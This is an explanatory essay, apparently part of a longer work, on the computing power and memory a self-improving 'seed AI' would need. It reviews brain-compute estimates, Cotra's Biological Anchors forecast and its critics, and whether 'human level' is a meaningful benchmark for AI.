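In a brain, a synapse both stores information and computes. A GPU stores numbers in separate memory and has to fetch them before using them. Each second, a 2022 GPU could perform up to 10^15 simple operations but fetch only about 10^12 bytes, so it had to use each byte about 1,000 times to run at full speed.

A network with one byte for each of 10^14 synapses would take up 10^14 bytes, which is also Moravec's figure for the brain's memory. A chip that reads 10^12 bytes per second would need 100 seconds to read through it once. Cannell says a single GPU of 2021 had enough computing power for a brain-sized network but less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold it. Spreading the network over 1,000 GPUs solves the memory problem, and those GPUs then have enough computing power for 1,000 copies, because all the copies can use the same stored numbers each time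 the chips fetch them. On this view, anyone who can run one artificial brain can run a thousand, and running only one is inefficient.

The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synapse strengths that his brain simulation needed, so his program had to work out the simulated brain's anatomy again at every step.

Byrnes replied that a person's knowledge takes up much less space than their synapses suggest. He guessed that an adult stores at most about 10 gigabytes, roughly what someone would store by permanently memorising 100 bits every second for 25 years. A reader then reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books, and Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes. He kept his odds on the gaming PC about the same, although its GPU had only 24 gigabytes of memory.

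Cannell objected that compressing a memory saves space but takes extra computation, so Byrnes can't combine a low memory estimate with a low FLOP/s estimate. Byrnes doubts this because, by his rough count, the language model GPT-3 does more thinking per FLOP than the brain and stores its knowledge far more compactly. His comparison depends on how much a pass through GPT-3 resembles a human thought, which nobody has a good way to measure. Memory estimates range from 10^11 to 10^14 bytes, so memory is about as uncertain as speed, but it has received much less attention.

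### What current hardware can do

Chips have improved much since these arguments were made. NVIDIA's specifications describe a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin GPUs. At 8-bit precision, which Carlsmith guessed would be adequate, the site performs 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s, or 1.75 × 10^16 per chip. At the more exact 16-bit precision, each chip performs 4 × 10^15. These are peak rates, and real programs run slower. The table uses the 8-bit figures.

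| Estimate for one brain | Operations per second | Brains' worth on one Rubin chip | Brains' worth on 40,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall's best guess | 3 × 10^13 | about 600 | about 23 million |
| Moravec; upper bound from Byrnes | 10^14 | 175 | 7 million |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10^15 | about 18 | 700,000 |
| Kurzweil in 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | about 0.9 | 35,000 |
| Bostrom | 10^17 | about 0.2 | 7,000 |
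| Emulation, spiking neurons | 10^18 | about 0.02 | 700 |
| Emulation, electrical detail within cells | 10^22 | almost none | 0.07 |
| Emulation, cell chemistry | 10^25 | almost none | 0.00007 |

The largest data centres are much bigger than this one. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average.

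A single large data centre has ample memory and speed for one brain, but its advantage is smaller in memory. According to Wccftech, one Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory and can read 22 terabytes per second. That is enough memory for the 100 gigabytes that Byrnes allows, but a network with a byte for every synapse would need about 350 chips. The 40,000-chip site has 12 million gigabytes, enough for about 120 such networks if each has to store different memories. It would be fast enough to run 700,000, based on Carlsmith's figure.

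By most estimates, hardware now has many times the computing power needed to match one brain. The exceptions are estimates for emulations that copy the inner workings of cells, a level of detail few people think an AI would need.

On the lower estimates, computers as powerful as the brain became affordable years ago. By 2009 Hall thought a hobbyist could afford a machine at his best-guess level, about a decade earlier than he had predicted. In 2015 Grace calculated that renting Moravec's brain-equivalent would cost about $3 an hour, and remarked that if Moravec was right and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have begun. It hadn't, which supports McCarthy's view that AI lacked ideas but gives little support to his view that the computers of the 1970s were fast enough. The software that eventually worked came from training large neural networks,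 which takes far more computation than running them.

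## From the brain to the cost of training: the Biological Anchors forecast

A computer fast enough to run a mind may be far too slow to train one. A language model does a fairly modest amount of arithmetic for each word it writes, but training it takes more arithmetic per word, over hundreds of billions of words. Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) estimates that training GPT-3 on the kind of computer that runs it would have taken tens to hundreds of years. OpenAI instead used a much larger machine for a few months.

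Moravec and Kurzweil asked when computers would match a working brain, but left out the computing needed for training. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI describes the framework as treating computing power as a key bottleneck to AI progress.

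Transformative AI need not be a seed AI, since a system could transform the economy without improving itself. But an AI that could carry on AI research by itself would very probably be transformative, so Cotra's estimate is also a rough guide to how much hardware a seed AI needs.

### The six anchors

Each anchor is a biological quantity from which Cotra estimated the cost of training. Three of them start from the size of the brain. She took Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and guessed that the AI designs of 2020 were about ten times less efficient, so her model would need 10^16 FLOP/s to work at human speed. She then multiplied three numbers:

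training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

The number of examples needed depends on the size of the model. Cotra guessed that the model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. She assumed that doubling the parameters takes about 1.7 times as many examples.

Cotra was least sure about the length of an example, which she called the effective horizon. This is roughly how much experience a model needs before its performance can be scored. A next-word prediction can be scored immediately, while an attempt to run a company might take years to score. She thought anything from a second to several years was plausible, so she made separate estimates for short, medium and long horizons.

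The formula gives about 3 × 10^30 FLOP for a round figure of 10^13 examples at the short-horizon median of 32 seconds each. Cotra's median is 10^31 FLOP because she used a range of values for each input. Lengthening the examples to nine hours multiplies the compute by about 1,000, and lengthening them to a year multiplies it by another 1,000.

The genome anchor keeps the brain's speed but assumes far fewer parameters. Since the genome is so much smaller than a list of the brain's synapses, a model might need only one parameter per byte of genome, or about 750 million. Each training example would then have to last years, because natural selection depends on how an organism fares over its whole life. Cotra doubted that researchers could design anything so compact, since nobody was doing it even though the savings would have been enormous. A mouse's genome is about as big as a human's, and by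 this reasoning a model that learned new video games quickly should have cost about $2 million to train in 2020, but researchers had tried to build one and failed.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra estimated the computing done by every nervous system since the first animals with neurons. She assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a tiny worm, or 10^4 FLOP/s. Together they would do 10^25 FLOP/s, or 10^41 FLOP over 10^16 seconds. The figure leaves out the computing needed to simulate the animals' world. Still, Cotra thought there was a 90% chance that this much computing, or less, would be enough. Training AlphaStar, DeepMind's program that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP, which the animals' nervous systems would have done in less than a second.

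The last anchor is the computing a single brain does while growing up.

| Anchor | Median training compute with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (about 32 seconds) | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (about 9 hours) | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (about a year) | 10^38 | 15% |
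| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that even evolution's total would not be enough.

### One lifetime of computing

A brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train, a tenth as much.

AI companies now rarely publish the training compute of their largest models, so any figure for 2026 is an estimate. If training compute has grown 3.6-fold a year since GPT-3, a rate Alexander takes from Epoch AI's data, the largest models of 2026 took about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, or 200 human lifetimes of computation. The 40,000-chip data centre NVIDIA describes could perform one lifetime of computation in about 24 minutes at peak speed.

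Cotra expected that training a transformative model with the methods of the time would take more than 10^24 FLOP. If that had been enough, somebody should have trained one by about 2022. GPT-3 had read as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes, and AlphaStar had played StarCraft for 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also be born with a head start from evolution, such as a sense of what faces look like. And manufactured things generally take far more energy to make than comparable things in nature. For these reasons, she raised the figure a thousandfold, to 10^27 FLOP.

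She then raised it again, to 10^28, because a training run of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP was already cheap, and she argued that some company would have paid for one if it could produce transformative AI. Her conclusion has held up, but this argument for it now looks weaker. Companies have since spent billions of dollars on larger training runs, so they were probably neglecting good opportunities in 2020.

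The lifetime figure is more useful as evidence of what is possible. If Carlsmith's estimate is about right, a human brain uses 10^24 FLOP to get from birth to professional skill, starting with whatever evolution built in. The largest training runs use about 200 times as much computation, so the hardware is already sufficient for a learner as efficient as a child, but we don't yet have a method for building one.

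### Turning operations into a date

To get a date, Cotra had to forecast when somebody could afford the training. According to Alexander, she made three main assumptions:

- Chip prices: a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and the price would halve about every 2.5 years.
- Algorithmic progress: the computing needed for a given result would halve every two to three years.
- Spending: the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and spending would then double every two years, up to about 1% of a country's GDP.

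At 2020 prices, the medium-horizon anchor's 3 × 10^34 FLOP would have cost $3 × 10^17, hundreds of times more money than exists. By 2045, the price of computing and the amount needed would each have halved ten times, cutting the cost about a millionfold, to $300 billion. Spending would have passed that level by then, so somebody could pay for the run.

Cotra did this for every anchor and combined the results according to her weights. The forecast gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and an almost 80% chance by 2100.

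In 2022, Alexander changed several of the inputs to see how much they mattered, and the median moved only to about 2065. This made the forecast look less sensitive to its inputs than it was, because his changes partly offset each other. He assumed faster algorithmic progress, which brings the date forward, but also less spending and a slower fall in chip prices, which push it back.

### Yudkowsky's objection

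Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the whole approach. The essay is an imagined conversation between him, Open Philanthropy and some earlier forecasters, and he argues roughly as follows:

1. The arrival date depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind takes at that level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first of these. They can't graph growth in knowledge, and they know almost nothing about how it affects the computing required.
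2. Biology does not fill the gap. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AI for the year in which computers could draw 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in different ways. They use computation in different ways too. That comparison seems more reasonable only because people know less about it.
3. Knowledge keeps growing, so whoever builds the first human-level AI will probably use a cheaper method than the forecaster has in mind. In about 2006, somebody online put the cost of repeating evolution at around 10^43 operations. Gradient descent, the method of small repeated adjustments that developers use to train neural networks, turned out to be far cheaper.
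4. A steady rate of algorithmic progress can't represent changes of this kind. It implies that someone using only the techniques of 2006 could have built a professional-level Go program with 8 to 16 times as much computing as DeepMind's AlphaGo, which Yudkowsky does not believe.
5. Forecasts of this kind have failed before. Each new forecaster corrected the last one's mistake by choosing a different biological quantity. Yudkowsky also cites Charles Platt's rule that people always predict AI in thirty years. Cotra's median was 32 years away.

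The fifth step is the weakest. Yudkowsky's main example is Moravec, who he says predicted human-level AI by about 2010. The AI researcher Paul Christiano commented on Yudkowsky's essay that this was probably a misreading. Moravec's 1988 book predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would be fast enough for human-level AI before 2010, and a $1,000 computer by 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, looked through the book and thought it predicted that machines would surpass people in every important way within fifty years, or by 2038, which no longer looks like a failed forecast.

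Platt's rule is not very well supported either. Alexander reports that Matthew Barnett fitted a line to a collection of past forecasts and found that it matched the rule poorly. The match improved when Barnett dropped predictions later than 2100, but the median forecast was then 25 years away.

The first four steps are much stronger, but they support uncertainty better than they support an early date. Yudkowsky has the imagined Open Philanthropy point out that if the estimate is worthless, it can't also be known to be too high. He concedes that there is "some justice to that" and separates the two claims. He concludes that the biological estimate provides very little information about timing, and he believes for other reasons that Cotra's dates are too late.

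### An upper bound or a best guess

Holden Karnofsky, who was running Open Philanthropy at the time, defended the report in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful. Cotra estimated the cost of one expensive route to transformative AI, training an enormous neural network by brute force. If that route would work and somebody can afford it by 2052, transformative AI should arrive by about then, whether by that route or a cheaper one. The estimate is therefore a soft upper bound, and it does not require anyone to copy the brain or to keep using the methods of 2020.

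Karnofsky also answered the comparison with watts, in a reply that Alexander quotes. He argued that AI had improved steadily as it used more computing power, and had begun to show insect-like abilities at around an insect's computing power. If electricity use had a similar record, he would want a forecast based on electricity too.

Yudkowsky responded to the upper bound by arguing that the expensive route might not work at all. He suspected that a model built like GPT-3 would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level, however large it became. His guess has held up poorly. Larger models of the same general design went much further, although developers also added new kinds of training.

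Cotra's choice of a headline figure is harder to defend. She saw reasons to think her dates were too late and others to think they were too early, and she treated them as a central estimate. The 2052 date still looks reasonable as an upper bound, but it now looks far too late as a best guess.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has worked with Open Philanthropy, defended forecasts based on computing in general in the top-voted comment on Yudkowsky's essay. He argued that the computing used for AI had grown by many orders of magnitude and the human labour by only a few, so computing probably explained more of the progress. More computing also lets researchers run more experiments, which helps them find better algorithms. Shulman thought forecasts based on inputs like these "do relatively OK" by the admittedly low standards of technology forecasting.

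Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, doubted that any reasonable amount of computing power would let an old chess-search method match AlphaGo, or a 1960s-style chatbot match GPT-3. Mark Xu replied that every algorithm has a range within which more computing power helps, and that new algorithms are valuable largely because they extend that range.

According to Christiano's chess figures, a team with modern software could have won the 1995 computer chess championship on about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget. With modern hardware and the old software, it could have won for less than a thousandth of the cost. By that measure, hardware had improved much more than software. But the 1995 software could not have reached the standard of 2015 on any realistic machine, and by that measure software mattered more. The measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on how hard the task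 is, and Cotra's forecast went wrong on this point.

### How far off the forecast was

Alexander returned to the subject in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026). By then, most forecasts of human-level AI ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Cotra had given transformative AI less than a 10% chance of arriving by 2030. Alexander compared her assumptions with a 2025 review by John Crox that used Epoch AI's measurements.

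| Growth per year | Cotra's forecast | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used in the largest training runs | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Both together ("effective compute") | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

(The 2.8 is the forecast total divided by its algorithmic part.)

Cotra was close on both spending and chip prices, which is impressive given how absurd a billion-dollar training run seemed in 2020. She didn't account for companies training for longer. Her largest error by far was on algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year, not the 30% she forecast. On a logarithmic scale, which suits compound growth, algorithmic progress accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7.

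Over six years, 3.6-fold annual growth multiplies effective compute by about 2,200, while 10.7-fold growth multiplies it by about 1.5 million. The middle of Cotra's range was about 10^35 FLOP, twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3. Constant growth at her rate would cover that distance by about 2042, and at the measured rate by about 2032. Correcting only her figure for algorithmic progress gives about 2033, so that figure accounts for most of the difference. Her actual median was later than 2042 because she expected growth in spending to slow.

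Cotra had warned readers about it, writing that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". She relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computing it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. By 2019 the best program needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not aim at it directly, as they could at a well-defined test, and because it might require solving several separate problems.

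Even without her adjustment, the AlexNet result implies progress of only about 70% a year, so most of the error came from the evidence she started with. By 2019, matching a 2012 program was easy, and most of the ways to do it with less compute had already been found. Progress was much faster on the hardest tasks, as in Christiano's comparison with chess in 2015.

Others had noticed this weakness earlier. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the report's elaborate calculations depended on one or two inputs. He mainly criticised the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper, but he also pointed out that little research supported the figure for algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster. He also criticised Cotra for using a single value for this rate instead of a range, which would have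 given much more weight to early dates.

### Whether the method was sound

Alexander concludes that the method was basically good but one bad input made the forecast wrong. Crox put Epoch AI's figures into a later version of the model and got a median of 2030, which is close to what many people in AI now expect. Alexander also finds that the disputed anchors hardly affect the result. The high and low ones roughly cancel out, and a forecast based only on a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same date.

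Critics of the retrospective think this is too lenient on the method. Averaging helps when several people measure the same thing and make unrelated mistakes. Cotra's anchors are different guesses about what to measure, and some may have nothing to do with building an AI. If an estimate based mostly on worms is irrelevant, offsetting it with a low estimate gives no reason to trust the ones in between. The critics also point out that a forecaster can adjust so many uncertain inputs until the model gives a date that already seemed plausible.

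I. J. Good and the other early writers had no measurements of this kind, so a model whose errors people can find and correct is still an advance. But only part of Cotra's model has been tested. Epoch AI could measure how fast effective compute grew, but nobody can yet check whether 10^35 FLOP, the quantity Yudkowsky said was unknown, was the right target. Six years of growth at the measured rate brings the largest training runs to the equivalent of about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods, which is above the lifetime anchor's median and below those of all the other anchors. If transformative AI arrives soon, the target was too high, and the corrected model agrees with current expectations partly by luck.

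Cotra's horizon is the length of the examples a model learns from, rather than the length of the tasks it can do. Alexander goes by task length when he thinks progress has already ruled out the shortest horizon, since AI can do tasks that take people hours and is still not transformative. Language models do most of their learning by predicting the next word, which is about as short as an example can be. If they can then do hours of work, that supports the short-horizon anchor, because it suggests that skills learned on short examples carry over to long tasks. Some researchers told Cotra in 2020 that they expected this.

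Alexander also disagrees with Yudkowsky's supporters about whether the change of method that Yudkowsky predicted has happened. Around 2024, developers began to train models to reason at length before answering, and the length of the tasks that models could complete started to rise faster. Alexander considers this an acceleration of the existing trend, too small to explain much of the forecast's error. His critics see the new training as the kind of discovery that a forecast based on training compute would miss. It does look like a change in how AI uses computing, since some of the improvement now comes from using more compute after training. But it built on the existing models, and Yudkowsky had expected something that would make the old calculation irrelevant.

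### The missing feedback

Cotra's model assumes that algorithmic progress continues at a fixed rate regardless of what AI can do, so it leaves out recursive self-improvement. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version in which AI helps with the research, and the median moved from 2053 to 2043. Crox's date of 2030 comes from this version, so it depends to some extent on AI helping with research, as well as on the corrected growth rates.

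Alexander does not think feedback explains why the original forecast was late, because feedback had barely begun to have an effect by February 2026. The fast algorithmic progress of the early 2020s came mostly from people with growing amounts of computing power.

For a seed AI, the most important consequence is that the hardware requirement falls as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a training run that needed 10^35 FLOP with the methods of 2020 needs about 10^32 with those of 2026. An AI that speeds up the search for better algorithms therefore reduces the computation needed to train its successor.

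## Why human level may be the wrong yardstick

Cotra used the brain to measure how much hardware an AI needs, and Loosemore used a human researcher to measure how much skill it needs. But a seed AI could do without much of what a person has and would have some advantages no person has. It might therefore become capable of recursive self-improvement well before it matched a person, or match a person in most ways and still not be capable of it.

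### Abilities that research does not use

Carlsmith counts computing power as enough only if it could support every mental task a brain can perform, including catching a ball and reading a face. A seed AI only has to be good at AI research, which people can do even if they are blind, clumsy or socially awkward. If much of the brain does work that research doesn't need, a seed AI could run on less computing power than a brain has.

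Yudkowsky replied to this kind of reasoning in 2002 by describing intelligence as a system of parts that depend on one another, like the organs of a body, so that removing one may stop the whole from working. He thought that human reasoning depends on the machinery of the senses, which already existed when general intelligence evolved. For example, a designer might leave the area of the cortex that seems to specialise in recognising faces out of an AI that never meets anybody, but evidence from people with brain damage suggests that this area also helps with other kinds of fine visual expertise. Early AI researchers did leave out the senses, and their programs failed. Yudkowsky admitted that this proves little by itself, because the programs also lacked other human abilities, such as walking on two legs.

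The evidence from language models since then is mixed. GPT-3 learned from text alone, and models trained that way went on to write working programs, so an AI can evidently do a good deal without sight or hearing. But these models learned programming along with many other skills, not through a separate module that developers built for it. This fits Yudkowsky's suspicion that specialised AI can't match people in most single fields. AI research may be especially hard to separate from other abilities, because it includes judging other people's results and guessing what a model's users will want.

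Leaving out the unneeded abilities would also reduce the hardware estimate less than it seems. If AI research uses only a tenth of the brain, the estimate falls by a factor of ten, but published estimates of the brain's computing power differ by far more than that.

An average person is also too low a standard for skill, as Loosemore's household machine illustrates. A seed AI may therefore need less hardware than a whole brain but more research skill than most people acquire.

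### Speed, copies and extra hardware

Brains and computers also work at very different speeds. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and Yudkowsky uses a figure of 200. A modern GPU's clock ticks about 10^9 times a second, five million times as fast as that figure.

That ratio does not mean that an AI thinks five million times as fast as a person. As *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains, a GPU does nothing useful in a single tick. On NVIDIA's A100, even reading from the L1 cache, a small store of very fast memory, takes about 30 ticks. A language model also has to compute every layer of its network before it produces the next piece of text. But *LLMs can be faster* points out that no law of nature requires a human-level AI to think at human speed. The speed of current models depends partly on how people choose to use the chips.

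According to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, spreading a model over more chips in theory makes it four times as fast each time the cost per token, or piece of text, doubles. Suppose a company has 8,000 chips, each running one copy of a model at the pace of a human researcher. Making a copy four times as fast would take eight chips, because each chip would do half as much useful work.

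| Chips per copy | Number of copies | Speed of each copy | Time for 8,000 separate one-day jobs | Time for one 400-day chain of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 1× human | 1 day | 400 days |
| 8 | 1,000 | 4× human | 2 days | 100 days |
| 64 | 125 | 16× human | 4 days | 25 days |

The company should run many slow copies if the work divides into separate jobs, and fewer fast ones if each step depends on the one before. In practice, it can't go far down the table in trading copies for speed, because messages between chips take time to arrive, however short they are. Epoch AI identifies this delay as a crucial reason why companies don't run models much faster. Still, a human laboratory can hire more researchers but can't combine 64 of them into one who thinks 16 times as fast.

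Software has other advantages that grow with the supply of computing power. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, point out that a company can copy an AI along with everything it has learned. A human laboratory, by contrast, has to train every recruit separately. Identical copies can also pool what they learn by averaging the adjustments each would make to its parameters.

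Computers are also much easier to expand than brains. Yudkowsky cites an estimate that the front part of the human brain grew sixfold, relative to what one would expect in a primate, over about five million years. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a sixfold increase takes 3.9 years, and a project with a promising result can also buy more chips. He also expected AIs to share thoughts and memories so directly that the line between one mind and a group might disappear. People cooperate on hard problems because nobody can build one big human, but he thought a bigger mind would often be better than a bigger group, just as one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees.

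The comparison doesn't favour machines in every respect. Yudkowsky thought neurons had built-in support for recognising patterns, which could take a great deal of computation to imitate. Genewein and colleagues note that analogue devices may be able to compute with less energy.

The best reply is that most of these advantages affect how much work a system does, but a seed AI's work must also meet a certain standard. If one copy can't tell a promising research question from a useless one, 8,000 copies may produce 8,000 useless projects. Loosemore makes the same distinction as Hall between faster and better thinking, and expects better thinking to be harder to achieve. Human level therefore still sensibly describes what one copy can do, but it is a very poor guide to what a company with thousands of copies can do.

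### Human equivalence as a "chimera"

Yudkowsky made a more radical objection in the same 2002 paper. He called human equivalence a "chimera", in the sense of both a mythical creature and an awkward hybrid. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Humans were the first species intelligent enough to do science. People find human-level intelligence around them because it takes about that much to ask the question, and this gives no reason to think that intelligence can go no higher.
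2. Modern humans have existed for only a short time, and nothing in their history suggests that evolution had reached a limit.
3. Even if evolution had reached one, a limit on what evolution can do with neurons need not apply to what programmers can do with transistors.
4. A machine with different hardware and a different design will have different strengths, so there is no reason to expect the human balance of abilities.

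AI would stay at human level only if every way of improving it further failed at that same point, which Yudkowsky considered too much of a coincidence. He thought AI might remain below human level for a long time, or far above it, but he saw no reason to expect it to stay near human level for long.

The argument is strong against a permanent ceiling. Genewein and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, that AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of AIs working together. The argument is much weaker as a prediction about timing, because even without a ceiling, an AI could improve steadily for decades while remaining between a dull person and a brilliant one in intelligence.

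Slower progress near human level would not be a coincidence for language models, because they learn mostly from human writing. Predicting what people write teaches a model roughly what people know. To go much further, it needs another source of information, such as experiments or problems whose answers a computer can check. Yudkowsky assumed in his argument that the human range had no special connection to how an AI would learn.

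### How long AI took to cross the human range

His prediction can be compared with the history of particular tasks, of which chess has the longest record. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the first program to play at beginner level to 1957 and the first rated above every human to 2006. Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but one match does not establish that a program is the stronger player overall.

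AI also took decades to cross the range of human skill in other games. In draughts it took about 38 years, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*. That period ended in 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the champion Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of illness. In Go it took more than 30 years, according to Grace (2020), *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, estimated that AI took about 21 years just to reach a high professional standard in that video game.

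| Task | Beginner level | Top or near-top human level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 21 |
| Classifying photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

The exception is classifying photographs, described in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image* (2020). Programs spent at least 14 years below the level of an untrained person, then took three years to pass the better of two trained people. The human range was narrow here, from a median score of 81% among five untrained people to 94.9% for the top scorer. Hardly anyone practises this task, so a real champion might have scored higher, and programs might have taken longer to pass that score.

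So in most of these tasks AI spent decades in the human range, and chess ratings suggest that this is because the range is wide. Elo ratings predict how often one chess player will beat another, and human ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to a record of 2,882. The best program's rating rose from about 800 in 1957 to 2,902 in 2006, or 43 points a year, and then to 3,558 by 2020, or 47 points a year. These rates are rough, because the 1957 figure comes from a graph for which AI Impacts could find no source, and ratings of computers and people are not strictly comparable. But they show no sign that progress stalled or jumped at the human level. Yudkowsky was right that nothing special happens there, but the human range was much wider than he supposed.

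*How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* makes the same case about intelligence in general, disputing a well-known chart that puts a village idiot and Einstein almost side by side. Yudkowsky has since agreed that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from one to the other, but he adds that it still took less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years.

Language models' progress in mathematics fits his revised view better than the games do. In 2020 GPT-3 got most four-digit additions wrong, and by 2026 AI was proving famous conjectures. Six years is short compared with 49, but long enough for AI to change research greatly before it can do all of it.

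None of these cases tests Yudkowsky's claim about self-improving machines, since people made nearly all the improvements. An AI that was already redesigning itself might cross the same range much faster. But the data show that an AI can outperform most people at something for years without beating the best, and a seed AI may need to be close to the best.

### Proving theorems and counting mugs

The chart and the chess ratings both place ability on a single line, an assumption that looks doubtful in 2026. AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) cite a version of the proof that covers a more general form of the conjecture and is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof, constructed by AI, about the Navier–Stokes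 equations, which describe how fluids move. It shows that a solution can blow up to infinity in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid.

Some models of the same generation can't reliably count how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. That question comes from a test by Kelly and colleagues, who wrote simple questions that at least one model from a panel got wrong, then grouped each with close variants. They dropped every group in which fewer than three in four people got the original question right, and many more that had ambiguous or faulty questions. This left 136 groups of four questions.

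The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The human volunteers, using only pen and paper, got 90.8% of the original questions right. The best models did better than a typical volunteer even though Kelly and colleagues had built the test from mistakes by slightly older models.

The models did worse when they had to be consistent. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, and the top five models averaged 85.8%. There is no comparable human figure. A person who made random mistakes at the volunteers' rate would get all 16 answers right only about a fifth of the time, but someone who has counted the mugs correctly once can probably do it again.

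Questions that were harder for people tended to be easier for models, with a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy across 19 kinds of question. People found logical deduction hardest, but models almost always got it right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for models. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Kelly and colleagues chose every question because some model had failed it, so the order of difficulty is more trustworthy than the size of the differences. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 questions about images, also found that models were consistently weak on visual tasks that people find easy.

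More reasoning does little to help with visual tasks. When Kelly and colleagues made one model, Gemini 4 Carbon, reason less, its consistency score fell by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and step-by-step tasks but by only 3.1 on visual ones. This suggests that the visual mistakes come from how the model takes in an image, which longer reasoning can't fix. It is also good evidence that sight is largely separable from the abilities that research needs. A system that can prove theorems might therefore be a good mathematician even if it miscounts objects in pictures and is a poor match for a human brain.

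No single "human level" fits such a system. *Superhuman isn't well specified* describes asking whether a model is at human level as trying to reduce many separate abilities to one yes or no. The answer depends on which abilities count and which humans set the standard, and even the heads of Google DeepMind disagree on that. Genewein and his co-authors, who include the company's co-founder Shane Legg, define AGI as a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, and they expect the first one to be superhuman at many of them. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that he proposed a test in which an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity, as Einstein had done by 1915.

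An AI could meet Legg's definition years before it met Hassabis's. Neither fits a seed AI very well, because the median human can't do AI research and many good AI researchers could not have derived general relativity.

Human ability also changes over time. The record human chess rating of 2,882 is probably higher than it would have been without computers, because top players learn from them. Genewein and colleagues describe an absurd extreme, in which humans could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it. To rule this out, they define superintelligence by comparison with tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on one problem, using only the technology and knowledge of 2010.

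### Why people keep using it

Despite these problems, nobody has a better scale for general ability than human level. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed one that doesn't refer to humans. It scores a system by its average performance across every task that a computer could in principle present, with simpler tasks counting for more. Nobody can run that test, and Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, use it only to give their looser definitions some grounding. Loosemore concedes that no precise measure of general intelligence extends far beyond humans. His scale for superhuman machines still starts from human level, which he writes as 1H, and a system that makes discoveries a thousand times as fast is 1,000H.

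Human researchers are also the only proof that AI research is possible without help from something more intelligent. If a machine can do everything they do, at least as well and at a similar cost, it can certainly keep AI research going. Human level is therefore a sufficient standard, just as Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power is probably a sufficient amount, but this doesn't show how much less would be enough. The proof also comes from a whole research community, with its libraries and arguments, so matching one researcher may not be sufficient.

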